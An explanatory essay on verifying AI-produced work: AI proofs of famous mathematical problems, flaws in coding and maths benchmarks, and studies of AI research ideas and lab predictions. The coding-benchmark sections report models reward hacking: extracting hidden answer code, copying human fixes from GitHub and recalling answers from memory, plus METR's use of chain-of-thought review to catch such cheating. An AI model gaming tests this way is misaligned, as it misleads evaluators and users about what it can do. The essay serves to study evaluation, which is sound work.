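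The medallists' argument is about a *surrogate outcome*, an early measurement used in place of the later outcome that matters. A solved problem was a good surrogate for new understanding as long as people could rarely get one without the other. If an AI company now tries to solve as many famous problems as possible, the number of solutions may rise much faster than understanding, even if every proof is valid.

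In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, writes that the original piece's objections "will not age well". He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that ideas about what counts as understanding, and even as a valid proof, have changed before. Mathematicians already accept the classification of finite simple groups, though its proof spans thousands of pages and decades of work, too much for one person to absorb. Nguyen expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs in the same way.

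His example is a good answer to anyone who thinks one person must be able to understand an entire proof. It answers the complaint about Navier–Stokes less well, because the people who wrote each part of the classification could explain their part, and there may be nobody who can explain an AI-generated proof. Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford, called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof he did not fully understand.

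Few people on either side claim that a Lean check makes explanation unnecessary. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the Riemann proof to stand because he regards a Lean certificate as the strongest check available, but Torres notes that Aaronson also expects distilling the ideas to take years. Eugenia Cheng goes further than most in the other direction. In a column quoted by The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, she compares the proof to flying to the top of Everest in a helicopter, which would be a great feat of engineering but not mountaineering. Her comparison concerns whether the proof counts as doing mathematics, and someone who needs the theorem for another purpose can use it either way.

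The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which the International Mathematical Union and the Mathlib Initiative have endorsed, treats certainty and understanding as two things a proof should provide together. Alper and colleagues warn that AI systems can produce convincing but wrong arguments, and that translating between ordinary mathematics and code can also introduce mistakes. They suggest that journals and professional bodies might require human descriptions of the central arguments in automated proofs, and formal verification where appropriate. They also insist that press releases and blog posts cannot replace peer review.

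### From readable proofs to Lean alone

On 20 November 2026, the day Alpöge released his Riemann proof, Tao compared three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were. According to Torres's summary, the most digested was a human-readable claimed proof that solutions of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, can blow up. Next was a readable but incomplete version of such a proof, also only claimed, for the Navier–Stokes equations. The Riemann proof was the least digested because it existed only in Lean.

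These positions reflect how well people can follow a proof, not how likely it is to be correct. The Riemann proof was the hardest of the three to read, yet it passed an unusually thorough set of checks within a day. Readers of the incomplete Navier–Stokes paper could follow the ideas but could not confirm the theorem.

A proof can also move along the range as people simplify it. According to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*, the Riemann proof has since shrunk from 17 million lines of Lean to 300,000, or 76,000 in an extremely compressed version, and some Fields medallists have begun to understand it. Shortening helps only up to a point, since heavily compressed code can be harder to read than a longer version with clear steps. People simplifying the proof can run each shorter version through the same checkers to find out whether they have broken it.

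Understanding a proof can also help mathematicians see where else its method applies. Someone who knows only that the Riemann Hypothesis is true can use it in other proofs, and many papers already assume it. To prove something similar about a wider family of functions, they would need to know which parts of the argument depend on the zeta function. Gómez-Serrano found this missing from OpenAI's paper.

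### The Clay Institute's rules

The Clay Mathematics Institute's rules for its seven prize problems are probably the most explicit account of how a theorem becomes accepted. According to Dagens PS's *AI-beviset för Riemannhypotesen håller*, a solution must appear in a qualifying journal, survive at least two years of scrutiny after publication, and gain broad acceptance among mathematicians. Head Topics reports that the institute's board can accept a less formal kind of publication if its scientific advisers recommend it.

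Such flexibility has a precedent. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002 and 2003 and never submitted it to a journal. His papers were brief, and mathematicians became sure of the proof only after several teams had spent years writing out the details. The institute awarded him the prize in 2010, and he declined it.

The institute has also dealt with many claims that failed. When Indian newspapers reported in 2021 that Kumar Eswaran had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, the institute's president, Martin Bridson, said in The Hindu's *‘Riemann Hypothesis’ remains open, clarifies math institute* that the newspapers should ask why leading journals and specialists had not accepted the proof. That was a good test because an outsider had little else to judge the proof by. It is less useful for Alpöge's proof, which no journal had accepted by December 2026 but several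 independent programs had checked.

Bridson called Alpöge's proof "an announcement of historic significance", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing Its $1 Million* (2026). But he said the prize's rules dated from "a pre-AI era" and that the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award it. No journal had yet published a complete, readable account of the proof. If the institute applies its usual rules, the two-year wait after publication has not begun, and it could not award the prize before the end of 2028.

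Head Topics reports that the institute has moved the hypothesis from its list of unsolved problems to a new "active" category. The same page attributes the Lean proof to Michael Atiyah, who died in 2019, so its account needs confirmation.

Two years of scrutiny is a sensible safeguard for a proof that only people have read, as the Voevodsky case suggests. For a proof that several kernels have accepted, more reading is much less likely to uncover a logical error. The wait would still give mathematicians time to explain the argument and decide who deserves credit. Deciding credit may be difficult, because the rules allow the institute to divide a prize among several people but don't mention AI, and checking a proof in Lean doesn't show where its ideas came from. In the Navier–Stokes case, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University accuses OpenAI of copying an approach that he and Alpöge had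 spent months developing, and OpenAI denies having had access to their work.

### More proofs than referees

Refereeing depends on specialists having time to read, and AI systems can now write proofs much faster than specialists can read them. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. Torres cites a count of 377 separate results, most of them from a single prompt. One was a major step towards the Riemann Hypothesis, and Kontorovich told Roberts, in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, that a person who proved that result would instantly receive a Fields Medal.

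Suppose each of the 722 manuscripts needed two referees for three weeks each, which would be quick for a difficult proof. Reading them all would take about 83 years of full-time work. The physicist Matt Strassler, in a post collected by Planet Musings (2026), complains that there aren't enough experts in the world to verify all of the October papers and turn them into shorter ones that people can use. Journals have the same problem on a smaller scale. Scientific American reports that editors are receiving more AI proofs than they can vet.

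Many of OpenAI's manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and the company warned that those without them might contain errors. A referee who receives a formalized result can concentrate on whether the formal statement matches the claimed theorem, whether the result is new and whether it matters. Without a Lean proof, the referee also has to check the argument. In mid-November Buzzard noted that many of the October results had not yet gone through the tests he recommended for Lean proofs.

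Even a formally checked proof can take a specialist weeks to understand. One of the October results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is for computers to find approximate solutions to certain problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, spent several weeks almost entirely on the proof. She studied it with GPT-6 Astra and several colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who had posed the conjecture. By the end of October, when she gave two talks on the proof, she had identified its main new idea and some ingredients that might be useful elsewhere, including an unexpectedly simple way to bound a probability. The Fields medallists want this kind of explanation, but it required one of the few people best prepared to give it, and she covered one result out of hundreds.

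AI systems can also help people read proofs. Alessandro Masullo had worked for almost 12 years, without using AI, on his own proof of a more general form of the Riemann Hypothesis. Conrad, his former doctoral adviser, had been reading the manuscript for months, and they had planned to spend about another year on it. After Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted the 940-page draft online. About eight hours later, he added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of various AI models.

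This is weaker evidence against the proof than it may seem. Vakil gave no details of the problems and took no position on whether the strategy was sound. Masullo said the draft was not fit for submission, and Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* reports a note on page 522 reminding him to state and prove the main theorems about the zeros. Conrad considered the approach credible and without major gaps, although he had worked closely with the author. An AI system would probably find something wrong with almost any unfinished 940-page manuscript, whether or not its central idea was right, so a report of problems has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

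A specific objection is much more useful than a general verdict. If an AI system claims that a lemma on a certain page fails when a number is negative, a specialist can often check the claim in minutes. AI readers could therefore save referees a lot of time even if many of their objections are mistaken, as long as the mistaken ones are quick to dismiss. But when AI readers find no errors, that is reassuring only to the extent that they usually catch real ones, and nobody knows how often they do for proofs like Masullo's.

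Referees can judge whether the strategy in the Navier–Stokes paper that Tao called incomplete is promising, but they can't certify the proof while a step is missing. Buckmaster and Alpöge announced it on the same day as the Riemann proof. It concerns a fluid with no outside force acting on it, and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes the result as stronger than OpenAI's. In September, Buckmaster had held back another result because its Lean verification had not finished, as Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) recounts. In November, he and Alpöge announced this proof with a part still missing, so mathematicians again had to judge a claim by reading it.

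## Automated tests of code, and the experts who audit them

Programmers can check code by running it, which usually takes much less work than proving it correct or asking a specialist to read it. They write tests, which are short programs that run the code on an input and compare its output with the expected one. Incorrect code can pass because a test covers only the cases its author thought of, and correct code can fail if the author expected something that the task doesn't require.

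AI developers compare models on collections of test problems, called *benchmarks*. SWE-bench, from 2023, is one of the most widely used for coding. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each problem is based on a fault that someone reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects and a programmer later fixed. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. A computer applies the patch and runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. One checks that the fault is gone, and the other that everything else still works. A patch that passes all the tests counts as a success, without anyone having to read it.

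Some of the original SWE-bench problems were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 for a version called SWE-bench Verified.

### Passing without doing the task

Models sometimes pass tests by reward hacking, exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. METR (2026), a research organization that tests AI models, reported that in one evaluation task, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. A model that does this can submit the right answer without solving the problem, and a test that checks only the answer will pass it.

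In several runs for METR's *Research Update* (2025), an AI agent (a model that can use a computer's tools by itself) found the human programmer's own fix on GitHub. Anyone who sees this in the record of a run has good reason to overrule a passing test result, though perhaps not for every purpose. A copy of that fix is probably good code, so a user who only wants the fault gone may be happy with it. But the researchers wanted to know whether the agent could fix a fault that nobody had fixed yet. A copied fix is no evidence of that, so they left those runs out.

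### Code that passes but isn't ready to use

The same 2025 study compared test results with a full review. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken human programmers 1.3 hours on average. The model's code passed the programmers' tests 38 percent of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 patches, of which 4 had passed, and judged that none was ready to be added to the project without changes.

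The reviewers found that one of the four passing patches got the main function wrong, a plain error that the tests had missed. Their other complaints were about work that the tests didn't measure. For example, all four patches lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing patch.

Four passing patches are a tiny sample, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 problems from SWE-benchVerified. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers said whether they would merge each patch (accept it into the project), without being told whether a person or an AI had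 written it.

Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent. METR therefore divided the acceptance rates for AI patches by 0.68, which raises a rate of 34 percent to 50 percent. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' average score based on maintainers' decisions was 24 percentage points lower than the automated score.

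The adjustment is exact only if maintainers never accept a bad patch. If they accept 10 percent of bad patches, a raw rate of 34 percent means that about 41 percent of the patches are good. An error in the other direction is also possible, because the maintainers may have recognized some of the human patches. That would make the 68 percent too high and the AI patches look worse by comparison.

Whether the maintainers were right to overrule the tests depends on their reasons. If a patch doesn't fix the fault or breaks other code, the tests wrongly accepted it, and a new test could prove it. But the maintainers also rejected patches for poor code quality, such as ignoring the project's style. Those patches may have met every requirement the tests checked, but the maintainers decide what goes into the project, so their opinion settles whether a patch is mergeable.

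These results don't show that AI models can't write mergeable code, because each model had one try and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their patches after a review. METR also notes that more recent models might get different results.

### Tests that fail good code

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in the six months before February 2026. To find out whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked the flagged problems. The reviewers found that 59.4 percent of the 138 problems had serious flaws in the tests or the description, which made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass.

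In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem involved a tool that draws diagrams of Python code but ignored some of the information in that code. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the human programmer had happened to write but the problem description didn't mention. A patch without a function of that name failed immediately, even if it solved the problem. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. For example, a programmer had fixed three faults in a mathematical function at once, and the tests covered all three, but the model was given a description of only one.

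Anyone can read the description and see that it doesn't give the function's name, so an engineer who overrules these failures isn't relying on taste. Being able to check the engineer's decision matters because OpenAI has a commercial interest in how benchmarks rank its models.

The 59.4 percent applies only to the audited problems, which were ones that models often failed. The audit found 82 flawed problems, so at least 16 percent of the benchmark's 500 problems are flawed. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, had earlier estimated that 5 to 10 percent were flawed.

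Flaws like these distort scores more as models improve. Suppose 16 percent of problems are impossible to pass. If a model solves 40 percent of the others, the flawed problems account for about 24 percent of its failures. If it solves 95 percent of the others, that share rises to about 79 percent. An expert who suspects that a failure is due to a flawed problem is therefore much more likely to be right when the model is strong.

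METR's maintainers found far fewer cases of tests rejecting valid patches. They looked at failed patches for 27 problems and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of them. But the researchers hadn't picked those problems for being hard, and a patch that fails a flawed test may itself be wrong.

If a flawed test rejects nearly every honest solution, a pass is mostly evidence that the model has seen the answer. OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered which version of the software had introduced the parameter. The audit also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could reproduce some of the fixes or problem descriptions from memory.

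OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, counting 200 as broken. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and counted 249 as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken overall. That may be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

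Some of the broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers found this to be the main problem in 9.4 percent of the benchmark, while the agents found it to be the main problem in 4.1 percent. Scores on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3 percent. If 30 percent of tasks are broken, at least 10 points of that score must have come from broken tasks, either because their tests were weak or because the model guessed or remembered the missing details.

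### Errors in the answer key

Mathematics benchmarks can have the same problem. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very hard problems, written by mathematicians, with answers a computer can check. The answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, so a model is unlikely to guess one even in many attempts.

Expert mathematicians reviewed every FrontierMath problem. According to Epoch AI, second reviews of a random sample found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (October 2025) cautiously assumed an error rate of 10 percent and concluded that another 20 percent of the problems were probably too hard for the models of the time.

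In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final count was higher. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, or 42 percent of the original 350. If the earlier reviewers counted errors the same way, they caught only about one faulty problem in eight. Some problems presumably seemed out of reach in 2025 only because they contained errors.

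Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all the models scored higher on the corrected version, while their ranking stayed similar. The old scores had therefore been a decent guide to which model was better at mathematics, but they understated how much the models could do.

### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol was meant to estimate the model's *50 percent time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the model attempted over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

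METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. The estimate depended heavily on how the researchers treated those attempts.

Suppose, for example, that a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 20 hours. Three succeed and three fail, all without cheating, and the other four pass by cheating.

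| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the example | Estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 3 of 10 | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 3 of 6 | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | 7 of 10 | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

In the example, the same model behaviour would give a time horizon below 20 hours if the researchers count cheating attempts as failures, about 20 hours if they discard them, and above 20 hours if they count them as successes.

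Counting cheating as failure is METR's standard rule. It suits someone who wants to know how much work the model will do as instructed, but it may understate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating would be fair if the model cheated equally often on tasks it could and couldn't do. If it cheated mostly on tasks it couldn't do, the remaining attempts make it look too capable. Discarding them also left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model can pass the tests by any means, which isn't what most users want to measure.

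So the 11.3-hour figure includes a judgment about the model's conduct, and experts can't use it to check that judgment independently. METR considers none of the three values robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, and concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of its competitors in software and research tasks. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

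Undetected cheating would count as success under all three rules. The amount of cheating can also depend on the wording of the instructions, so another team might get different results from the same model.

### What an audit can add

Detecting cheating requires looking at how the model reached its answer. METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's *chain of thought*, the text a model writes while it works through a task. An earlier evaluation used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning and found many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). This kind of review depends on the model writing down what it is really doing. If developers penalize suspicious reasoning in training, the model may learn to hide it, and METR credits OpenAI for avoiding such training.

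Auditors also need to sample both passes and failures. OpenAI's first audit selected problems that models often failed, so it was well suited to finding overly strict tests but not weak ones. METR's maintainers mostly read patches that had passed, so their decisions provide little evidence about whether tests reject correct patches.

The samples don't have to be huge. If 5 percent of a benchmark's passes were undeserved, auditors who read 60 random passes would have only a 4.6 percent chance of finding no undeserved ones (0.95^60). Sixty clean passes are fairly good evidence that fewer than 5 percent of all passes are undeserved. This assumes that the auditors notice every undeserved pass they read, and FrontierMath's early reviewers missed a lot even though they were experts.

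When auditors find a fault in a test, they can fix it and reapply the test to every model. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a fault in the program that graded one FrontierMath problem. It regraded the models' earlier answers and adjusted their scores, as *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes. A maintainer who notices that a patch breaks other code can add a test that catches the problem in every later patch.

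Letting experts rescore each answer according to taste would be much less reliable. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had once accepted, so a model's score could depend heavily on who reviewed its work. But qualities such as readability may have no adequate test. In those cases, reviewers can at least judge the code without knowing who wrote it, with accepted human patches mixed in to measure how strict they are.

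## Laboratory results and executed research ideas

The only way to find out whether a research idea works is to carry it out, which can take months, so funders and supervisors usually rely on experts who read the proposal. Because AI systems can now write thousands of proposals in a short time, it matters more than it used to whether experts can tell from a proposal which ideas will work.

### Scoring ideas on paper

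In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) compared ideas from people and from an AI system in natural language processing (NLP). They paid 49 NLP researchers to write one idea each, on topics such as reducing bias or improving factual accuracy in language models. An AI system built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet then produced a matching idea on the same topic for each one. It generated 4,000 candidates per topic, removed the duplicates and ranked the rest. For a third set of 49 ideas, Si chose the best AI ideas by hand.

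Every proposal followed the same template, and a language model rewrote them all in one style. In a small check, experts who tried to tell the AI ideas from the human ones were right half the time. Then 79 researchers, who didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 298 reviews with scores from 1 to 10.

The AI system's own top choices averaged 5.64 for novelty, against 4.84 for the human ideas, and this difference was significant in all three statistical analyses. The AI choices also scored higher on excitement (5.19 to 4.55), expected effectiveness (5.47 to 5.13) and overall quality (4.85 to 4.68), but lower on feasibility (6.34 to 6.61). Of these other differences, only the one in excitement was significant, and only in two of the analyses.

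The human writers' ideas were probably not their best. Thirty-seven of the 49 writers thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the writers ranked their idea in the top 43 percent of those they had worked on. The reviewers also often disagreed. When Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to pick the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

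### The same ideas after 100 hours of work

In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited researchers to carry out ideas from the first study. Of the 66 who started, 43 finished, 19 of them working on human ideas and 24 on AI ideas. Each researcher named some preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them, without learning whether a person or an AI system had written it. They had three months and spent an average of 103 hours (113 for human ideas and 94 for AI ideas). They could change details such as the data sets, but not the proposed method.

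Each researcher handed in the code and a short paper. A group of 58 reviewers, who also didn't know the source of the ideas, then wrote 181 reviews. Four scales appeared in both rounds of scoring:

| Scale | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Extra fall for AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 | 1.84 |
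| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 | 1.83 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 | 1.35 |

Before anyone carried out the ideas, reviewers rated the AI ideas significantly higher than the human ideas on all four scales. After execution, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more on every scale and ended up below those of the human ideas, but with 43 projects none of the final differences was significant. If each review counts as a separate data point, the human ideas score significantly higher on everything except novelty, including soundness, which only the second round rated (5.38 to 4.73). But reviews of the same project are not independent, so the comparison by project is safer. The study therefore gives good evidence that the reviewers' early preference for the AI ideas was mistaken, but only weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

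Chance may explain some of the fall. Across the first study, the AI ideas led by 0.4 or 0.5 points on expected effectiveness, depending on how they were chosen. Among the 43 ideas that people carried out, the lead was 1.17 points. If the larger lead came from unusually generous or harsh first reviews, the extra 0.7 or 0.8 points would tend to disappear in any second round of scoring, even without experiments. At least 1 point of the 1.83-point fall would still be unexplained.

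The written reviews suggest an explanation. Many first-round reviewers had assumed that the method would work. One called an AI idea exciting enough to publish "if the experiments show significant improvements". Second-round reviewers could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that reviewers had little reason to think about when reading the proposals. In six of the AI projects, the researchers replaced a planned human evaluation with a cheaper automatic one, but excluding these projects did not change the findings.

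The second round was still expert judgment, though much better informed. A reviewer scoring a project's effectiveness had measurements but had to decide whether a small improvement deserved a 4 or a 6. Reviewers might also have marked an idea down because someone carried it out poorly. They rated the two groups almost equally on code quality and faithfulness to the original idea, so execution is less likely to explain the difference.

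### How far to trust one score

A change in a reviewer's score between two rounds may mean very little if the score depends partly on the reviewer's mood that day. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, measured such changes with 63 researchers at Duke University, who rated seven ideas on each of two occasions, typically about three weeks apart. Six of the ideas came from an AI system. The seventh was a control, a human-written idea based on a recent paper in the researcher's field. It was the same both times, and the researchers did not know they would see it again.

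The control's average score rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10, which was not a significant change. Despite the paper's title, this is weak evidence that the researchers' standards drifted in any direction. The evidence that individual scores are noisy is much stronger. The scores' repeatability was only 0.59, where 1 means perfect repetition. One person's two scores for the same idea would have to differ by about 4.4 points for us to be 95 percent confident that the person had changed their mind.

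A single expert's score is therefore of little use for comparing two decent proposals. Detecting a one-point difference between two ideas would, by the same calculation, take about 20 ratings of each, even if all raters had the same standards. The execution study could detect differences of that size only because it averaged over many projects and reviews.

Noise like this can also make an AI system appear to improve. Zhang and colleagues adjusted an AI evaluator to match the first set of ratings, then used it to choose the AI ideas for the second. The apparent gain disappeared when they allowed for the change in the control's score. Without the control, they might have reported a success. But the change in the control's score was uncertain, so the experiment can't establish whether the adjustment helped.

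### Picking the idea that wins

Benchmark results can replace the second round of reviewers. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of competing ideas from AI conference papers, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules. They counted an idea as better if it had won on most of the paper's benchmarks, and they required at least three benchmarks. They then asked 25 NLP researchers to predict the winners of 45 difficult pairs. Five researchers with relevant experience judged each pair, and each spent about nine minutes on it.

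The majority vote was right for 48.9 percent of the pairs, about as good as tossing a coin. Individual answers matched the majority 75 percent of the time, but this is weak evidence of a shared professional opinion, because five people tossing coins would match their own majority 69 percent of the time.

Wen and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier comparisons and gave it a tool that searched for papers. On the same 45 pairs, this system was right 64.4 percent of the time. Guessing would land at least that far from 50 percent about 7 percent of the time. The system's 77 percent on the full set of 1,585 pairs is much too high to be luck, though the experts did not attempt that set. The system also scored 63.6 percent on unpublished projects, including some that began as AI ideas.

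These experts may still be good at rejecting hopeless ideas. Every pair of ideas came from a published paper, so somebody had thought both were worth testing. Among such ideas, an expert's preference seems to be almost no evidence of which will work better (a likelihood ratio close to 1), and a trained model may be a better guide to which to try first.

Without such training, language models have the same difficulty. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) showed a model 26 pairs of proposals. One proposal in each pair described a project that its authors had carried out, with the results removed, and the other was an AI rewrite of an earlier version of the idea. The model preferred the rewrite overall in ten pairs. Nobody had tested the rewrites, so some may have been better, but the model had no results to judge them by.

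### Predicting laboratory results

Experiments in the natural sciences may take months of work with cells or chemicals, so reliable predictions of their results would be even more useful. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* introduced BrainBench, an early comparison of models and specialists. Test-takers saw two versions of a recent neuroscience paper's abstract, one with the result changed, and had to choose the real one. The models beat the neuroscientists by a large margin, according to *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, a follow-up that used answers from 171 experts. But recognising a result is easier than predicting one, and the wording of the changed abstract might help test-takers identify it.

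In newer tests, models often have to predict the result itself. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about physics, chemistry and biology experiments published after March 2025. Fifteen models got between 14 and 26 percent right, and human experts got about 20 percent. The strongest models of late 2025 therefore outscored the experts, but were still too inaccurate to use for planning experiments.

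The experts were much better than the models at knowing which results they could predict. Both rated how predictable each outcome was without running the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5 percent on the outcomes they rated least predictable to about 80 percent on those they rated most predictable, while the models were right about 20 percent of the time whatever rating they gave. Kahneman and Klein's advice to ignore how sure an expert feels doesn't seem to hold here. A chemist's claim that a reaction obviously won't work deserves a lot more weight than a hesitant guess. But the experts' average accuracy was only 20 percent, so at most about a fifth of their answers can have come from the group with 80 percent accuracy.

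*Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models could rank experiments by their measured results. The models had up to eight hours per task, web access and a powerful processor for simulations. In one task, they ranked 13 versions of a chemical reaction, differing only in one additive, by how much product each yielded. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings average 0. The best model averaged 0.478 on the 100 public tasks. That figure depends partly on how the researchers chose the tasks, since they judged difficulty using trial runs, mainly with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. No model influenced the choice of 16 further tasks, which came from unpublished experiments. On these, 12 of the 13 model set-ups did significantly better than chance.

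More computation did not bring the predictions closer to the laboratory results. GPT-6 Astra typically took 4.8 times as long at its highest setting as at its medium one but scored no higher. The models' rankings agreed with one another more than with the measurements (0.52 against 0.33), so several AI systems may recommend the same molecule because they share a mistaken rule of thumb.

### What a laboratory test can settle

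One set of the unpublished experiments compared such a prediction with measurements of how strongly nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, bind to the spike protein of the virus that causes COVID-19. The laboratory made a reference nanobody and 14 variants, each with one amino acid changed. An AI system ranked them from their sequences by how strongly they would bind. The laboratory had measured the binding with an assay that gives a stronger signal when more of the nanobody attaches.

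Suppose the variant the AI system ranked highest gives a strong signal. If the reference, which acts as a control, also gives an unusually strong signal that day, the assay is a more likely cause than the variant. Tu and colleagues report that the laboratories repeated their measurements in all of these experiments. The repeats show how much the signal varies by chance, and when two variants differ by less than that, the test can't show which is better. For the public tasks, the researchers avoided groups of experiments with such small differences.

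With 14 variants, one may well look better than the reference by luck alone, so the laboratory should repeat the experiment with the variant that appears best. An AI system that predicted in advance that one particular variant would be better would avoid this problem, which is one reason to record predictions before the measurements.

A good result settles only the claim that the laboratory tested. A variant that binds well may be hard to produce, so the laboratory measured yield separately. Binding is also a surrogate for stopping an infection, and only clinical trials can show whether a treatment helps patients. An AI system might rank the variants correctly for the wrong reason, so a specialist who doubts its explanation could be right even though its prediction succeeded. Testing that explanation would take another experiment, one where competing explanations predict different results.

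### Two papers that their judges rejected

Some research has no single measurement to predict. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave AI agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the main question from each of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resemble its training data. The agents had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and extra computing for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

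The agents did all the engineering, including literature searches, repairs to faulty computing set-ups and hundreds of experiments. People fixed a bug in the agent software, extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing. The reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, because the data sets were small or hand-picked and the conclusions went far beyond the evidence. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw many of the same failures.

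The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. They may have marked the agents down for taking a different approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Two papers are also too few to estimate a success rate. Before the experiment, 12 collaborators gave a median estimate of 30 percent for a paper's chance of at least a weak acceptance. If that estimate was right and the two results were independent, the chance that both papers would fall short was 49 percent.

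Whether the reviewers were right depends on the objection. In the second project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. A single working detector based on the model's internals would prove the agent's conclusion false. But Nguyen's objection would stand even if every later attempt failed, because a handful of failures didn't justify the conclusion at the time. Any careful reader can check for this error in the reasoning.

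The choice of data is easier to test. Other researchers could repeat the agents' experiments on larger data sets from real use. If the findings held, the reviewers' worry would have been reasonable but mistaken. When the task is to build a working detector, they could also run the agent's best attempt and the original paper's method on the same new data.

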